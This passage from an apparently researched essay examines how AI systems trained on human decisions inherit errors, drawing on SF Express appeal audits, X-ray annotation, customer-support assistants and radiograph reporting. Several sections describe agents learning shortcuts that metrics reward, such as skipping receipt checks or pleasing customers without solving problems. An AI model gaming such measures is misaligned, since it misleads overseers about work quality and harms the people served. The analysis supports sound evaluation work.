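0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 percent

of cases. Another agent repeats all the auditors' errors and makes mistakes of its own on a further 10 percent of cases. It is right only 70 percent of the time but scores 90 percent. Testing on more of the same auditors' decisions would just make this ranking more certain.

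Medical researchers face the same difficulty. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) points out that a model trained on one person's labels learns that person's version of the standard. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) adds that when experts often disagree about the answers, an expert may score no better than someone who labels cases at random. This may apply to the damage appeals too, since Zha and colleagues attribute about 40 percent of the errors their refined written rules still made to cases where the right answer was ambiguous.

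Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, tested how much the choice of scoring standard matters. Fifty-one high-school students judged whether 50 knee X-rays showed arthritis, with and without advice from a deliberately imperfect AI model trained on the labels of a public X-ray collection. When the researchers scored the students against labels from that same collection, the advice raised their accuracy from 60.4 to 65.3 percent.

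A radiologist and two trainees then graded the X-rays without seeing the public labels, and found 23 of them too borderline to classify. On the other 27, the students' accuracy rose from 78.4 to 80.8 percent with the advice, a difference that could be chance. Most of the apparent benefit had come from the borderline X-rays. The new panel's grades are also imperfect, since its members often disagreed before they discussed the cases, and 27 X-rays is a small sample. But the experiment shows that a benefit that is clear under one standard can become doubtful under another.

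At SF Express, the auditors also saw the system's advice before making the decisions that the company used to score it. Zha and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated accuracy by an unknown amount. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, people switched to an AI's answer in about a third of the cases where they disagreed with it. If the auditors did the same, a system they would have agreed with 70 percent of the time on their own would score 80 percent. The effect on the held-out cases is harder to guess, because they predate the 22 days and it is unclear what advice the auditors saw on them.

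The same decisions are meant to guide further changes to the rules, so the bias could build up. Zha and colleagues suggest gradually dropping human review for cases in which the system is confident. But on the 139 test cases, it reported high confidence in 70 percent of its correct decisions and 64 percent of its incorrect ones, so its confidence is a poor guide to which cases need human review.

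Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada handles uncertain cases more cautiously. Its *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* describes a tool that approves the eligibility of routine applications for visitor records, using some rules that come from machine learning on past files. The tool never refuses an application. It sends anything that isn't routine to an officer instead of approving it by default, and an officer also makes the final decision on routine cases. But the department checks whether the tool's results are consistent with full human review, so it could miss errors that officers commonly make.

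### Selecting by results

A developer can avoid treating every recorded decision as correct by training on the outcomes as well. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied an assistant trained this way for customer-support staff at a large American software company. Its developer fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on past chats labelled with outcomes, such as whether the worker had resolved the problem and how long it took. The developer also gave extra weight to chats by top performers. The assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents, and workers could use, edit or ignore its suggestions.

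The study covers about 3 million chats by 5,172 workers, 1,636 of whom received the assistant. Those 1,636 received it at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the researchers could compare changes in their performance with changes among colleagues who didn't have it yet. On average, the assistant raised the number of problems a worker resolved per hour by 15 percent, from about two. Average resolution rates and customer satisfaction did not change significantly.

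With the assistant, the least skilled fifth of workers resolved 36 percent more problems per hour. Workers with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as workers with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most skilled fifth didn't become significantly more productive, and their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant may have distracted the best workers or led them to accept adequate replies instead of writing better ones. These workers' chats also supply training data for later versions of the assistant, so a lasting decline in their quality could eventually make it worse.

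Managers decided who received the assistant first, which could have biased the results. But the estimates were similar when the researchers used other methods to account for this, and in a pilot where the company randomly chose who received the assistant among about 50 workers.

After the assistant was introduced, the similarity between low-skilled and high-skilled workers' messages rose from 0.55 to 0.61, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, and the low-skilled workers' writing changed more. This suggests that good workers' practices spread, but it could also have happened simply because everyone was sending text from the same assistant.

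Outages provide better evidence of learning. When the assistant was down, workers who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before getting it. This was true of workers who had often followed its suggestions but not of those who had usually ignored them. However, outages were rare, and the researchers could measure only the length of these chats, so it is unclear whether the workers also became better at solving problems.

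Weighting records by results can reduce how often an agent copies a shortcut if some workers avoid it. Suppose nine clerks each skip 80 percent of receipt checks and a tenth never skips one. If their logs are equally long, an agent that imitates them by sampling its actions at the rates in the logs will skip 72 percent. If the developer uses audit results to give the careful clerk's log nine times the weight of each other log, the agent will skip 40 percent. If all ten clerks skipped checks at the same rate, weighting whole logs would not help.

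The customer-support study doesn't show how much the outcome information contributed, because the company didn't try a version trained without it. The controlled test by Kang and colleagues is better evidence on that question. The study also measured the performance of support workers who chose which of the model's suggestions to send. The same model might have done much worse acting alone.

### Shortcuts that good results reward

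Measures of results can also favour shortcuts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the best support workers often ask more questions before offering a solution, which avoids wasting time on the wrong problem. A label that rewards short chats counts against those questions unless they save time within the same chat. A label for resolved problems could reward a worker who closes a chat after the customer gives up, depending on who decides what counts as resolved. A satisfaction score can reward reassuring phrases whether or not the advice works.

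The workers already had reasons to favour these measures. Managers estimated that bonuses for targets such as chats per hour and resolution rate made up 20 to 40 percent of a typical worker's pay. Even before the developer used similar measures to train the assistant, staff may therefore have neglected whatever the company didn't measure, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts.

A developer who picked the top invoice clerks by approvals per hour would pick the ones who skip checking receipts. Picking the clerks with the fewest overpayments would be better but requires long records, because overcharges are rare and a clerk who skips most checks may not miss one for some time. Until that happens, the clerk would look as accurate as a careful colleague and faster.

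*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how two measures of the same work can diverge. In early 2024, Alibaba randomly gave about half of 5,940 newer customer-service workers an assistant trained partly on service chats. The researchers measured speed, customer ratings, and whether customers came back with the same problem within three days.

Workers with access to the assistant identified problems 7.9 percent faster, and their average rating rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. But the share of customers who came back, normally 38 percent, did not change significantly. Ni and colleagues explain that the assistant helped staff communicate but did not change which remedies they could offer. A developer who looked only at ratings would have concluded that the assistant improved the service, and would not have known that customers' problems were no more likely to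 stay solved.

Among the fifth of workers with the highest previous ratings, access to the assistant lowered ratings by 0.28 points and raised repeat contacts by 0.9 percentage points. These workers spent more time away in other customers' chats and took longer to reply, which suggests that the assistant disrupted how they juggled conversations rather than leading them to copy worse practices.

Repeat contact is an imperfect measure of whether a problem was solved. Customers who give up don't come back, and a customer may return several times after a worker correctly refuses a refund. Repeat contact is still useful alongside ratings, because a friendly reply that solves nothing can earn a good rating but lead to another contact.

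### Checking the work itself

Some deployments include a direct check of whether the work was correct. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied a model that drafts X-ray reports and was trained on data from the 12-hospital system that uses it. Radiologists checked and edited the drafts during normal care. The researchers compared 11,980 reports written with the model's help with an equal number that the same radiologists had written earlier without it. Average time per report fell from 189 to 160 seconds.

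Other radiologists then reviewed 800 of the reports without knowing who had written them or whether the model had helped. They rated the reports written with the model and those written without it as equally accurate, within the study's margin of error. The hospitals also issued corrections to 17 reports written with the model and 16 written without it, which is almost the same rate.

This review could detect shortcuts that a measure of agreement with radiologists' reports would miss. If radiologists had often overlooked a finding and the model had learned to leave it out, a reviewer who noticed it on the X-ray would mark the report as wrong. The reviewers could still have overlooked the same findings as their colleagues, and they agreed with one another only moderately. They also rated the finished reports, so the study doesn't show how accurate the model's unedited drafts were.

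Zha and colleagues propose a related test for SF Express, in which auditors would decide cases without seeing the system's advice. This would remove the influence of the advice but not the auditors' own shortcuts. To detect those shortcuts, the company could have other auditors reinvestigate a random sample of approved appeals without seeing the original decisions. If they examined 200 appeals and found that 10 percent should have been rejected, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. These auditors would need enough time to investigate each appeal fully, because at the usual pace they might approve the same ones by default.
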